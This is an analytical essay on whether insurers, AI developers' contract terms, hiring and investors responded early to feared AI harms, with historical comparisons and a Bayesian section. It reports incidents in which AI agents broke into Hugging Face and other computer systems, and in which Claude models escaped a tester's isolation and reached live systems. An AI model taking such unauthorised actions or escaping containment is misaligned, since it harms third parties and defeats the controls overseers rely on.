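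The limit binds only the parties to the contract. If a customer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue both the customer and the developer for its whole loss. A customer that had to pay could recover at most a year's fees from the developer, so customers who fear rogue agents have good reason to object to the limit.

### Copyright and dangerous capabilities

Developers accepted more liability for copyright. In August 2023 OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property, but the promise excluded the model's output. A customer that published an infringing article written by the model would have had to defend itself. By May 2025 the promise covered the model's output and had no upper limit.

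JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM among the companies that had made promises like OpenAI's by the end of 2023. An unlimited promise to pay other people's damages passes the test of cost. But authors were already suing OpenAI over copyright by the summer of 2023, so the promises were reactive, and they concern ordinary AI liability. They also helped win customers, and a developer could hardly refuse to make one when its competitors had.

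OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't indemnify customers for harm caused by dangerous capabilities. Their indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, so they don't apply if a customer's agent breaks into another company and the victim sues the customer.

| Term | Versions of 2023 and 2024 | Versions of 2025 and 2026 | Main harm concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Any loss to the customer |
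| Legal costs over a model's output | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; OpenAI's 2023 terms don't | Both cover intellectual property claims | Copyright |
| Restrictions on use | No breach of usage policies; no building of competing models | OpenAI adds a ban on bypassing safety measures | Misuse |
| Responsibility for the account | OpenAI's customers answer for all activity | Anthropic's customers do too; OpenAI adds a duty to oversee agents | Agents' errors and unauthorised actions |

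The ban on bypassing safety measures comes closest to an anticipatory response. It appears in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement but not among the restrictions in its 2023 terms, and it came six months before the public learned that spies had used Claude for hacking. It is still weak evidence, because the ban applies equally whether a user wants instructions for a weapon or a rude joke, and OpenAI's separate usage policies may already have prohibited both.

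The ban also costs OpenAI little. Under the agreement, a customer who breaks the ban must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, however large, because the 12-month limit doesn't apply.

### Who answers for an agent?

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots", including purchases the agents make for them. Customers must also set suitable limits on the agents and review what they do. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

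The timing suggests a reaction to the incidents, but OpenAI may instead have been writing rules for a new product. The duties also add less than they seem to, because since at least 2023 OpenAI's terms had made customers responsible for everything that happened under their accounts. Anthropic's 2024 terms did not include such a sentence, but its current terms do. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* describes a version that took effect in June 2025. If that version contained the sentence, Anthropic added it more than a year before the public knew about rogue agents.

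OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), published a year before the Hugging Face breach, prohibits people from using the agent for fraud, scams and spam. OpenAI was evidently already thinking about dishonest users, but the September 2026 terms also require honest users to watch what the agent does.

A court might still have trouble applying the new terms to a rogue agent. They refer to what agents do on the customer's behalf, and a customer could argue that an agent that abandoned its task to attack a stranger was no longer acting for them. The developer might have written the clause out of worry about such attacks, or about ordinary mistakes such as an agent ordering the wrong product.

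Anthropic made a more specific change in August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it began requiring outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to keep the tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor the model continuously. These conditions pass the test of exposure because they apply only to especially dangerous tests, and meeting them takes testers time and money. Anthropic introduced them in reaction to a mistake in an outside tester's setup that had let Claude models reach the internet and break into real computer systems, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

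### Audits and incident notices

Since May 2025 at the latest, OpenAI's standard terms have let customers request a copy of its most recent independent security audit once a year, and leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security. The 2023 terms gave them neither right. These rights are weaker than those a customer worried about dangerous models might ask for, such as inspecting the developer's safety tests or being told quickly when an agent escapes.

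Customers therefore gained some power to check on OpenAI before July 2026. But the audits cover the security policies and controls for the services OpenAI sells. An auditor could approve how OpenAI protects customers' files without asking whether a model in training can reach the internet.

Anthropic's terms moved in the opposite direction. Both 2024 versions required each party to tell the other promptly if it suspected a breach of the other's confidential information, but the current version does not. Other documents that form part of the contract may still require notice. Even the old clause wouldn't have required notice when an agent entered a government website, unless the agent also exposed a customer's information.

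Developers offer standard terms to everyone, but banks and other large customers often negotiate their own contracts in private. Some may have won the right to incident reports long before July 2026. To find out, a researcher would need to see those contracts or survey the lawyers who negotiate them.

### Money "in the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, once warned investors that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It explained that nobody knew what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans.

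The warning did concern an unprecedented future, but a world without a role for money could be one of plenty or of ruin, as could the "extreme outcome" in Andrews and Farboodi's study. The warning also had an ordinary legal use, because investors who had read it would find it harder to sue if the company put its mission before profit. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement, under which the mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit.

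Investors gave up more than OpenAI, which risked at most deterring a few of them by printing the warning. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, accepted a limit on its profits of 100 times that sum, and got no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

The limit was expensive only for an investor who believed in AGI. Suppose an investor thought a $1 billion stake had a 1% chance of returning $500 billion without the limit. The limit would take away $400 billion in that case, an expected cost of $4 billion. If the investor put the chance at 0.001%, the expected cost would be only $4 million. An investor who accepted the limit may therefore have simply thought AGI was unlikely.

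By late 2024 investors wanted different terms, and they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional one without limits on profits. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) recorded OpenAI's plan to turn its limited liability company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

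OpenAI's investors accepted limits on their profits when AGI seemed remote and bargained to remove them when it seemed closer. This is consistent with a growing belief that OpenAI would be very profitable. It isn't evidence that investors had become more worried about catastrophe, because removing a profit limit doesn't protect them from a catastrophe.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the provision from the first investment in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

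The table sets out the main versions and what each side gave up.

| Version | Main term | Microsoft gave up | OpenAI gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights stop at AGI | Rights to the most advanced future models | A licence to some earlier technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Little, since the investors' profits come first | The chance to end the rights before its systems could earn that much |
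| October 2025 | An expert panel must confirm AGI; Microsoft keeps rights to models through 2032, including after AGI | Rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware | The power to declare AGI alone; sole control of models after AGI |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on technological progress | Its exclusive licence; payments above a fixed total | Microsoft's revenue payments; the chance that AGI would end its own |

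Microsoft gave up something significant by accepting the first version, at least on paper. If it had been certain that AGI would arrive within five years, it would have been investing in technology it was about to lose. But as with the limit on profits, anyone who thought AGI was far away would have seen themselves as giving up little.

Under the profit test, whether the clause applied had almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model was. A model could help terrorists build a weapon long before it could earn $100 billion, and the clause wouldn't apply, while harmless but extremely popular software could meet the test.

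Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the AGI clause, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. The expert panel added in that month's revision protected Microsoft from an early or self-interested declaration. The revision also let Microsoft build AGI without OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft had to respect limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration. The limits could have slowed a dangerous project, but they were well above the size of existing training systems, and they also protected OpenAI from a competitor.

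The revision did refer to safety in one phrase, which said that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI would come "with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement deals with AGI mainly as a question of who may sell what, and until when.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and *The Verge* both read this as the end of the AGI clause. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, so on that reading the companies dropped the clause just as models were becoming more dangerous.

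The companies may still have expected AGI. A payment that depends on a disputed definition can lead to a lawsuit, which becomes more likely as the event gets closer, and fixed dates are easier to plan around. A payment schedule that runs to 2030 also isn't evidence that either company thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, because a contract is useful only if both companies survive to enforce it.

### Counting safety staff

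A developer that expects its models to become dangerous can hire people to control them. Job cuts are harder to interpret, because companies also cut staff when AI can do the work. A company that replaces 200 support staff with a chatbot is responding to what AI can do and what it costs, so an outsider can't infer anything about danger from the cuts. The same applies if a developer replaces some of its content moderators with software.

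*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many people the leading developers employ to make AI safe. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working on it full-time at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

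Mentat points out that it is unclear what the estimate measures. Suppose a developer has 50 people studying loss of control, 150 blocking abusive users and 100 protecting its models from theft. It could fairly report 50, 200 or 300 safety staff. Counts based on published research would miss most of the people working on abuse and theft.

A count from one month also can't show whether developers responded, because safety staff might have been 1% or 6% of the workforce two years earlier. A researcher would need counts from several dates using the same definition, or a monthly series of job advertisements. Pay data would also help. If developers raised salaries faster for safety researchers than for other researchers with similar skills, they would be spending more to fill those jobs.

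### Recruitment before the incidents

The rest of the evidence on hiring is anecdotal. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post online by September 2025, an employee writes that more capable models and agents could let "bad actors" cause very significant harm. The employee gives this as the reason Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, and needed more machine-learning specialists.

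That was about two months before the public learned of the espionage campaign, and the post's stated motive was a future harm. The post therefore meets both parts of the definition of an anticipatory response, unless Anthropic's staff had already detected the campaign, which was under way that month. Recruiters also have a reason to make a job sound important. The post shows that somebody at Anthropic expected serious misuse, but not how many people the company hired because of it.

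OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) reports that Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists to stop people from using its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. The entry, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, is dated 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach.

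Criminals had already used AI to commit cybercrime and fraud, so the hiring in those areas was reactive. The hiring to address nuclear weapons was anticipatory, because the public knew of no comparable case. The OECD classed the report as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had been harmed. Filling all 32 posts would cost $16 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person. That spending shows that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but a company of its size could spend as much on a danger it considered very unlikely. Governments and large customers also want to see such precautions.

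### Teams that closed

OpenAI has also closed teams that worked on the most serious risks. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI that is smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for such systems.

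OpenAI's promise of computing power would have been an expensive response to a harm nobody had observed, and much stronger evidence than a few dozen job advertisements. But it is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because OpenAI could abandon the team within a year.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. OpenAI said it would spread the Superalignment team's work across its research groups, and Olson still counted about 200 safety staff there in 2026. But safety staff who depend on product teams for their budgets may find it harder to delay a product. The closures are at least inconsistent with the simple view that developers put steadily more effort into control as their models improve.

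### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic disclosed its largest known reassignment of staff after the incidents. In a post on 31 August 2026, the company said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is almost as many as the roughly 170 safety staff Olson attributed to Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, although the definitions differ.

It is unclear when the move began. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as one of Anthropic's new measures. eSecurity Planet says it was temporary and part of an earlier company-wide security push. If the engineers moved after Anthropic discovered the break-ins by its models, the move was reactive. If they moved before, Anthropic may have been responding to the growing abilities of models such as Mythos, or to outages or ordinary data theft.

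The transfer is stronger evidence when judged by cost. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the move lasted three months, Anthropic spent about $19 million of their time on work that produces no new product. The move also delayed their other work, which could easily have been worth more than their salaries. A company that only wanted to look careful could have advertised the same number of jobs and filled them slowly.

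## Did markets respond early to earlier feared harms?

Insurers, lenders and home buyers have been warned of unprecedented harm before, from nuclear power, the year 2000 computer fault, cyberattacks, rising seas and nuclear war. Each warning gave private actors a reason to act early, and in most of these cases we can now compare what they did with what happened.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear energy to private companies in the United States. They soon asked insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability coverage, according to Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an insurer's account from 1959. The whole insurance market could probably offer no more than $20 million for any one risk.

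In the spring of 1956 insurers formed two pools, which shared the risk among more than 200 memberships and together offered $60 million of coverage per nuclear plant. The insurers had little idea how likely an accident was. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of a major accident at a large reactor. Some experts refused to estimate the chance of one, and others put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion each year. The study's estimates for a complete meltdown ranged from no deaths to 3,400, and from $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

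Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The Act required reactor operators to show they could pay a set amount in damages, usually by buying insurance. The government promised to cover up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total of the two sums. Insurers wanted a cap, and so did others. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that from the beginning people generally argued that commercial nuclear power would require a limit on the liability of electric utilities and reactor suppliers.

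Artzt and deVadoss treat the episode as a precedent for AI, because no insurer would cover a nuclear accident without limit. But insurers had at least tripled the cover they offered. They began excluding nuclear accidents from ordinary business policies only in March 1958, six months after the Act. They did so mainly to keep pool members from having to pay twice for the same accident, once through the pool and again through the policies of many of the plant's suppliers. Ordinary policies still covered some nuclear risks, including uranium mining and the commercial use of radioactive isotopes. The AI exclusions of 2026 came with no comparable pool to replace the cover they removed.

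Premiums can be a poor guide to probabilities, as the pools' prices show. For the full $60 million of cover, they quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year. If the annual chance of a full-limit loss had been one in 100,000, the highest of the experts' figures, the expected loss would have been $600 a year, so the premiums were roughly 50 to 600 times as high. Smaller accidents could explain part of the gap. But Butler describes the rate-setting as largely "flying by the seat of your pants", and the pools were charging largely for the use of their capital. They looked at what banks charged for standby loans, between $150,000 and $300,000 a year for $60 million, and set a minimum of $1,000 per million dollars of cover for power reactors, however remote the danger.

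How much insurance customers bought also depended on the law. Most privately owned reactors were small. The Commission's formula required as little as $250,000 of cover for them, and their operators generally bought low limits. Some nuclear fuel makers, whom the government had not promised to protect, bought very high limits.

By 1959 the pools had received no claims. When the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The American Nuclear Society puts the pools' total payments over 43 years at $151 million, far below the $7 billion in the Commission's worst case. Insurers had limited their cover because of how large an accident could be, not how likely it was, so the low payments don't show that they were wrong to do so.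 The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 cost far more than the American pools could have paid.

### The year 2000 computer fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat the year 2000 as 1900. Banks could miscalculate interest or lose records of share trades. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the faulty code, and insurers excluded losses it might cause from their policies. Banks also feared one another's mistakes, since a bank with working computers could still lose money if its borrowers' systems failed.

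The date of the feared Y2K computer failures was known in advance, so the market response is unusually easy to see. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) found that about six months before the new year, banks began charging more for loans that fell due around it. Between 28 and 30 June 1999, the gap between interest rates on six-month and three-month loans rose from about 14 basis points to 28. At the end of September, three-month loans began to run to the new year, and their rate jumped far more than at the same point in 1996, 1997 or 1998.

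Non-financial companies also paid more to borrow. In December the gap between the interest rate they paid on one-month loans and the rate the American government paid rose from 32 basis points to a peak of 116. On a loan of $10 million, the increase came to about $7,000 for the month. Lenders were plainly worried, but a healthy company could easily afford the extra interest.

In the government bond market, by contrast, the liquidity premium on newly issued Treasury bonds shrank in the second half of 1999. This premium is the yield investors give up to hold new bonds, which are easier to sell than older ones. It usually grows when investors fear a shortage of cash.

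Sundaresan and Wang attribute much of the fall to options that the Federal Reserve began selling to bond dealers in October. Each option gave a dealer the right to borrow overnight around the new year at 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's target rate. The market rate had not risen that far above the target in the previous eight years, so the options would pay off only in a shortage worse than any in that period.

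On 27 October dealers paid 15 basis points for options covering the new year and 2.5 for options covering the week before. By 1 December the price of the new year options had fallen to 2. As a rough guide, if a shortage would have pushed the market rate two percentage points above the option's rate for one night, a price of 15 basis points corresponds to a 7.5% chance of a shortage, and a price of 2 to a 1% chance. Part of the new year price reflects the squeeze that happens at the end of any year. Sundaresan and Wang regard the evidence of a separate premium for the computer fault as suggestive rather than conclusive.

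Companies were paying more to borrow as the date approached, but a researcher who studied only Treasury bonds might have concluded that markets were growing calmer. The Fed's options protected bond dealers and did little for anyone else. Government intervention can therefore remove the signal from one market and leave it in another.

Borrowing rates were not unusually high at the turn of the year, and no dealer used the options, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*.

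### Judging a warning after successful prevention

The small number of serious failures on 1 January 2000 doesn't show whether the fear of the Y2K bug was exaggerated, though many people decided that it was. There could have been few failures whether or not the repairs were needed. Suppose 1,000 companies repair their systems and five suffer a serious failure. If 200 would have failed without repairs, the warning was right and the money was well spent, but if only five would have failed anyway, the repairs were useless.

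If companies that made few Y2K repairs came through as well as the others, much of the repair work was probably unnecessary. But this comparison can mislead, because companies that depended less on computers had less reason to repair them, and some received corrected software from their suppliers without asking. Tests made before the repairs are better evidence. An engineer could copy a bank's system, set the copy's clock forward to 2000 and record what broke, which would show how serious the fault was, whatever happened later. Similarly, if an AI developer delays a model and no attack follows, outsiders will need to know what the model did in tests before anyone fixed it.

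The unused options pose a harder version of the same problem. Peter Fisher of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which dealers who expected trading to dry up would withdraw as a precaution and so cause it to dry up. If the options reassured dealers enough to keep them trading, they worked even though nobody used them.

There is some evidence that they did. Dealers bid less aggressively in the later auctions, and the liquidity premium fell along with their demand. When Sundaresan and Wang added a measure of that demand to a model of the premium, the model explained 70% of the premium's variation, up from 37%. But demand and the premium may have fallen that autumn for separate reasons, since dealers were also hearing about successful repairs and bond markets were recovering from the crisis of 1998. The link held when the researchers extended their data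 back to August 1998, which makes the recovery a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out the news about repairs.

### Cyber losses under older policies

Insurers were much slower to deal with silent cover for cyberattacks. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and hit 40,000 computers at the drugmaker Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under a property policy that covered all risks it didn't exclude. Its insurers argued that the policy's war exclusion applied because a government had allegedly supported the attack. In December 2021 a New Jersey court ruled against them, according to Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2023).

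Most of the new restrictions came after the NotPetya attack. In January 2019 a British regulator told insurers to draw up plans for reducing unintended cyber cover, according to a timeline by the broker Marsh. That July, Lloyd's (2019) ordered insurers in its market to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to property damage policies from January 2020, two and a half years after the attack, and reached the last types of policy in July 2021. Anderson Kill thinks Lloyd's later exclusions for state-backed attacks were a reaction to court decisions such as Merck's.

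In this case, insurers reacted after harm had occurred, and regulators had to push for part of the response. Insurers that had just spent years clearing up silent cover for cyberattacks also had a reason to settle the policy wording on AI early, which may explain some of their apparent foresight.

### Homes and rising seas

Rising seas threaten to flood some coastal homes decades from now, so a buyer who takes the threat seriously should offer less today. *Disaster on the Horizon* (Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis, 2017) found that exposed homes sold for about 7% less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. Even homes that weren't projected to flood for almost a century sold for 4% less.

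Bernstein and colleagues found no difference in rents between exposed homes and others, which suggests that buyers paid less for exposed homes because of what they expected to happen later. If the homes were cheaper for some other reason, such as a worse view, tenants should also have paid less.

Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, compared the prices of homes that stand at the same height but that the sea would reach at different times. The times differ because land sinks in some places and rises in others. For example, if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it reaches a home one metre above the tide in 200 years when the land is stable, but in 100 years when the land also sinks by 5 millimetres a year. Comparing such homes removes most other effects of living on low ground. Eichholtz, Steiner and Yonder (2019) summarise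 the study as finding that prices were insensitive to this difference in timing.

The two results can be partly reconciled, because a buyer may check a house's elevation without knowing that the land beneath it is sinking. That buyer would pay less for low homes, as Bernstein and colleagues found, but would ignore the differences that Murfin and Spiegel studied. Eichholtz and colleagues also cite work by Baldauf and others showing that the effect depends on whether buyers believe in climate change, so results can differ from place to place.

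Either result could reflect reasonable pricing. If a home is certain to be worthless in 100 years, a buyer who discounts the future at 3.3% a year should pay about 4% less for it. At a discount rate of 5%, the reduction should be under 1%, which a researcher could easily miss.

In coastal Florida, home sales responded to the risk of sea level rise about five years before prices did. Keys and Mulder's *Neglected No More* (2020) reports that between 2013 and 2018, sales in the most exposed communities fell by 16% to 20% compared with less exposed areas, while prices in both kept rising together. Relative prices in the exposed communities fell only between 2018 and 2020, by about 5% from their peak. Cash purchases fell as much as purchases with a mortgage, and there was little sign that lenders were refusing loans, so buyers had apparently lost interest.

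Some of the response may have been reactive. Freddie Mac (2022), a company that buys American mortgages, found a significant discount on exposed Florida homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. It had no data on storm damage but adjusted for each house's condition at the time of sale.

Bond investors seem to have responded to a scientific warning without a storm prompting them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields*, studied bonds issued by coastal school districts, which would struggle to repay them if flooding drove residents away. Investors began to demand extra yield from exposed districts after scientists raised their projections of sea-level rise in 2013. The effect was small and depended mainly on a district's exposure in the worst-case scenarios. The researchers conclude that investors didn't expect many defaults soon.

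It is too early to say whether buyers and investors were right, since most of the flooding they fear lies decades ahead.

### Fear of nuclear war

Of these cases, a full nuclear war comes closest to a catastrophe in which nobody survives to be paid, so the most useful evidence is what people did with their own money. The economist Joel Slemrod asked whether people saved less when they feared a nuclear war. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on the same link between fear and saving when they argue that fear of extinction should raise interest rates.

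Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that Americans saved much less when the threat was greater, though he didn't consider the evidence conclusive. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), he compared 19 rich countries in the early 1980s. Where an extra 10% of the population thought a world war was likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower.

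That estimate is probably too large. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, but by 1989 only 29% did. If Slemrod's estimate applied to that change, the American saving rate should have risen by about nine percentage points, but no such rise occurred. Nineteen countries is also a very small sample for separating the effect of fear of war from everything else that affects saving.

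Evidence about individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving. The link remained after they controlled for many differences in income, background and psychology. Gloomy people may still save less for reasons the surveys missed. The result gives some support to the idea that people save less when they fear they have no future, but none of this work measured interest rates.

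Share prices moved much less during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. The day after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Dow Jones index fell 10.54 points, or just under 2%. It was the biggest drop in four months, according to Time magazine. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2020) finds a significant break in American share prices that day, but says that the effect of the whole crisis looks fairly limited at first glance.

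Investors may have thought that war was unlikely. They may also have seen little point in selling, because after an all-out war the cash would have been worth no more than the shares. Some of them made bets that would pay only in a war that left markets open. Gold rose to its highest price of the year in London, and speculators pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grain, copper and rubber because they expected shortages.

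An economist writing in Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort from small market reactions to a risk of apocalypse, because small risks add up when they recur. A 1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. No nuclear war followed in 1962 or in the 1980s, but that is weak evidence that the fear was excessive, because few people would have been left to study the worst outcome if it had happened.

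### The five cases compared

| Case | Timing | Type of response | Size | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Before any disaster at a commercial reactor | Shared cover with a firm limit; exclusions after the 1957 Act | $60 million per plant | American pools paid $151 million in 43 years; far costlier disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Year 2000 fault | Lenders acted about six months ahead, and repairs began earlier | Repairs, exclusions and dearer loans | One-month loans to companies cost up to 84 basis points more in December 1999 | Little damage, after repairs and help from the Fed |
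| Silent cyber cover | Mostly after NotPetya | Clearer wording, which either excluded or promised cover | All policies at Lloyd's by July 2021 | Harm came first; Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion |
| Sea-level rise | Before most of the expected flooding, partly after storms | Lower prices, fewer sales and higher bond yields | Home discounts from about zero to 7%; up to 20% fewer sales | Not yet known |
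| Nuclear war | Before any such war | Less saving; share sales in 1962 | Saving 4.1 points lower for each extra 10% who expected war; shares down about 2% in a day | No nuclear war |

In four of the five cases, at least some private actors seem to have responded before the harm they feared. They responded to a deadline, a scientific projection or a request for a very large insurance policy, and didn't need a past disaster to learn from.

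The responses were mostly small compared with the harm people feared. Lenders who feared that the financial system might stop working added less than one percentage point to the cost of a loan, and shares fell about 2% when nuclear war seemed possible. Insurers made bigger changes to the design of their policies than anyone made to prices, perhaps because a single claim could have ruined them.

The table can't show how often the early responders were right. The feared nuclear disaster happened abroad, but not in the United States, where the pools had limited their cover. The other three fears haven't come true on the scale people expected, but repairs and government help may have prevented a computer crisis, most of the flooding isn't expected for decades, and luck may explain why there was no nuclear war. Governments or regulators also intervened in nuclear insurance, the 1999 bond market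 and cyber cover, so those records don't show what private actors would have done on their own.

Early responses in four out of five cases also don't show that markets usually respond early. People remember and study these cases partly because something striking happened to a price or a policy. Suppose private actors responded early to 20 of 100 serious fears. If historians remember ten of those 20 but only five of the other 80, then ten of the 15 remembered cases, or 67%, will show an early response, even though the true rate is 20%.

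## How large must a response be to count as evidence?

Private actors sometimes respond early to a danger that turns out to be small, and sometimes ignore a large one. So a response is evidence of danger only if they respond more often when the risk is high than when it is low. The likelihood ratio compares the two cases by dividing the probability of an observation if the risk is high by its probability if the risk is low.

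An observer can use the ratio to update an earlier estimate:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 9 would raise those odds to even, or 50%, while a ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 10% even if the response looked dramatic.

In the examples below, a "high" risk means at least a 1% chance each year that a frontier model causes $10 billion in damage. The observer starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high. All the percentages in the examples are invented, because nobody has measured them.

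### Exclusions and silence in numbers

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are high-risk, and insurers exclude 90% of the high-risk technologies and 70% of the others from coverage. They would then exclude 90 high-risk technologies and 630 others. Since only 90 of those 720 are high-risk, learning that insurers excluded a technology raises the probability that it is high-risk from 10% to just 12.5%.

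Markets might not respond 80% of the time when the risk is high and 95% of the time when it is low. Among 1,000 technologies, 100 of them high-risk, there would then be no response to about 80 of the high-risk ones and 855 of the others. Seeing no response therefore lowers the estimated probability that a technology is high-risk from 10% to about 8.6%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

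| Observation | Chance if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusions | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| Exclusions | 100% | 70% | 1.43 | 13.7% |
| Exclusions | 90% | 35% | 2.57 | 22.2% |
| Exclusions | 90% | 10% | 9.00 | 50.0% |
| Silence | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| Silence | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| Silence | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
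| Silence | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 1.2% |

When insurers exclude a technology, the estimate depends mainly on how often they exclude fairly safe technologies. Even if they excluded every dangerous one, the estimate would reach only 13.7%. When markets don't respond, the estimate depends mainly on how often they fail to respond to real dangers.

The 70% figure may be too low for AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says insurers are deciding how much of the risk to keep, price separately or exclude, a motive it calls "far more mundane" than a sudden discovery of AI or a money grab. They would face the same decision with almost any new technology that their old policies didn't mention. If they excluded low-risk technologies 85% of the time, seeing exclusions would raise the estimate only to 10.5%.

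The ratio also depends on the harm. A general liability exclusion is almost useless to an insurer in a catastrophe, so the exclusion's ratio for catastrophic harm is close to 1.

Someone who sees both exclusions and quiet markets, which is roughly what has happened, should end up with a probability of 10.7% if the two observations are independent. People who disagreed at the start will still disagree, because exclusions alone would move one person from 1% to 1.3% and another from 50% to 56%.

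### How much silence weighs

Some writers treat the lack of a large market response as strong evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors think transformative AGI is unlikely by 2043.

But a danger affects a price only if investors notice it and their trades then move the price. Suppose investors notice a high risk 30% of the time and wrongly fear a low one 5% of the time. Suppose also that prices visibly respond 60% of the time when investors are afraid, and that something else produces a similar movement 2% of the time when they aren't. Prices would then show no such movement about 81% of the time when the risk is high and 95% when it is low, close to the figures in the first example.

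If prices always moved when investors were afraid, a lack of price movement would lower the estimate to 7.6% instead of 8.6%. If investors noticed 90% of high risks, it would lower the estimate to 5.1%. In this example, better-informed investors would make a lack of price movement more informative than better-functioning markets would.

In a report, AIUC describes the AI risks in older insurance policies as "largely unpriced" and in many cases unnoticed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). If that is right, flat premiums are little evidence that insurers have judged the risk to be low. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

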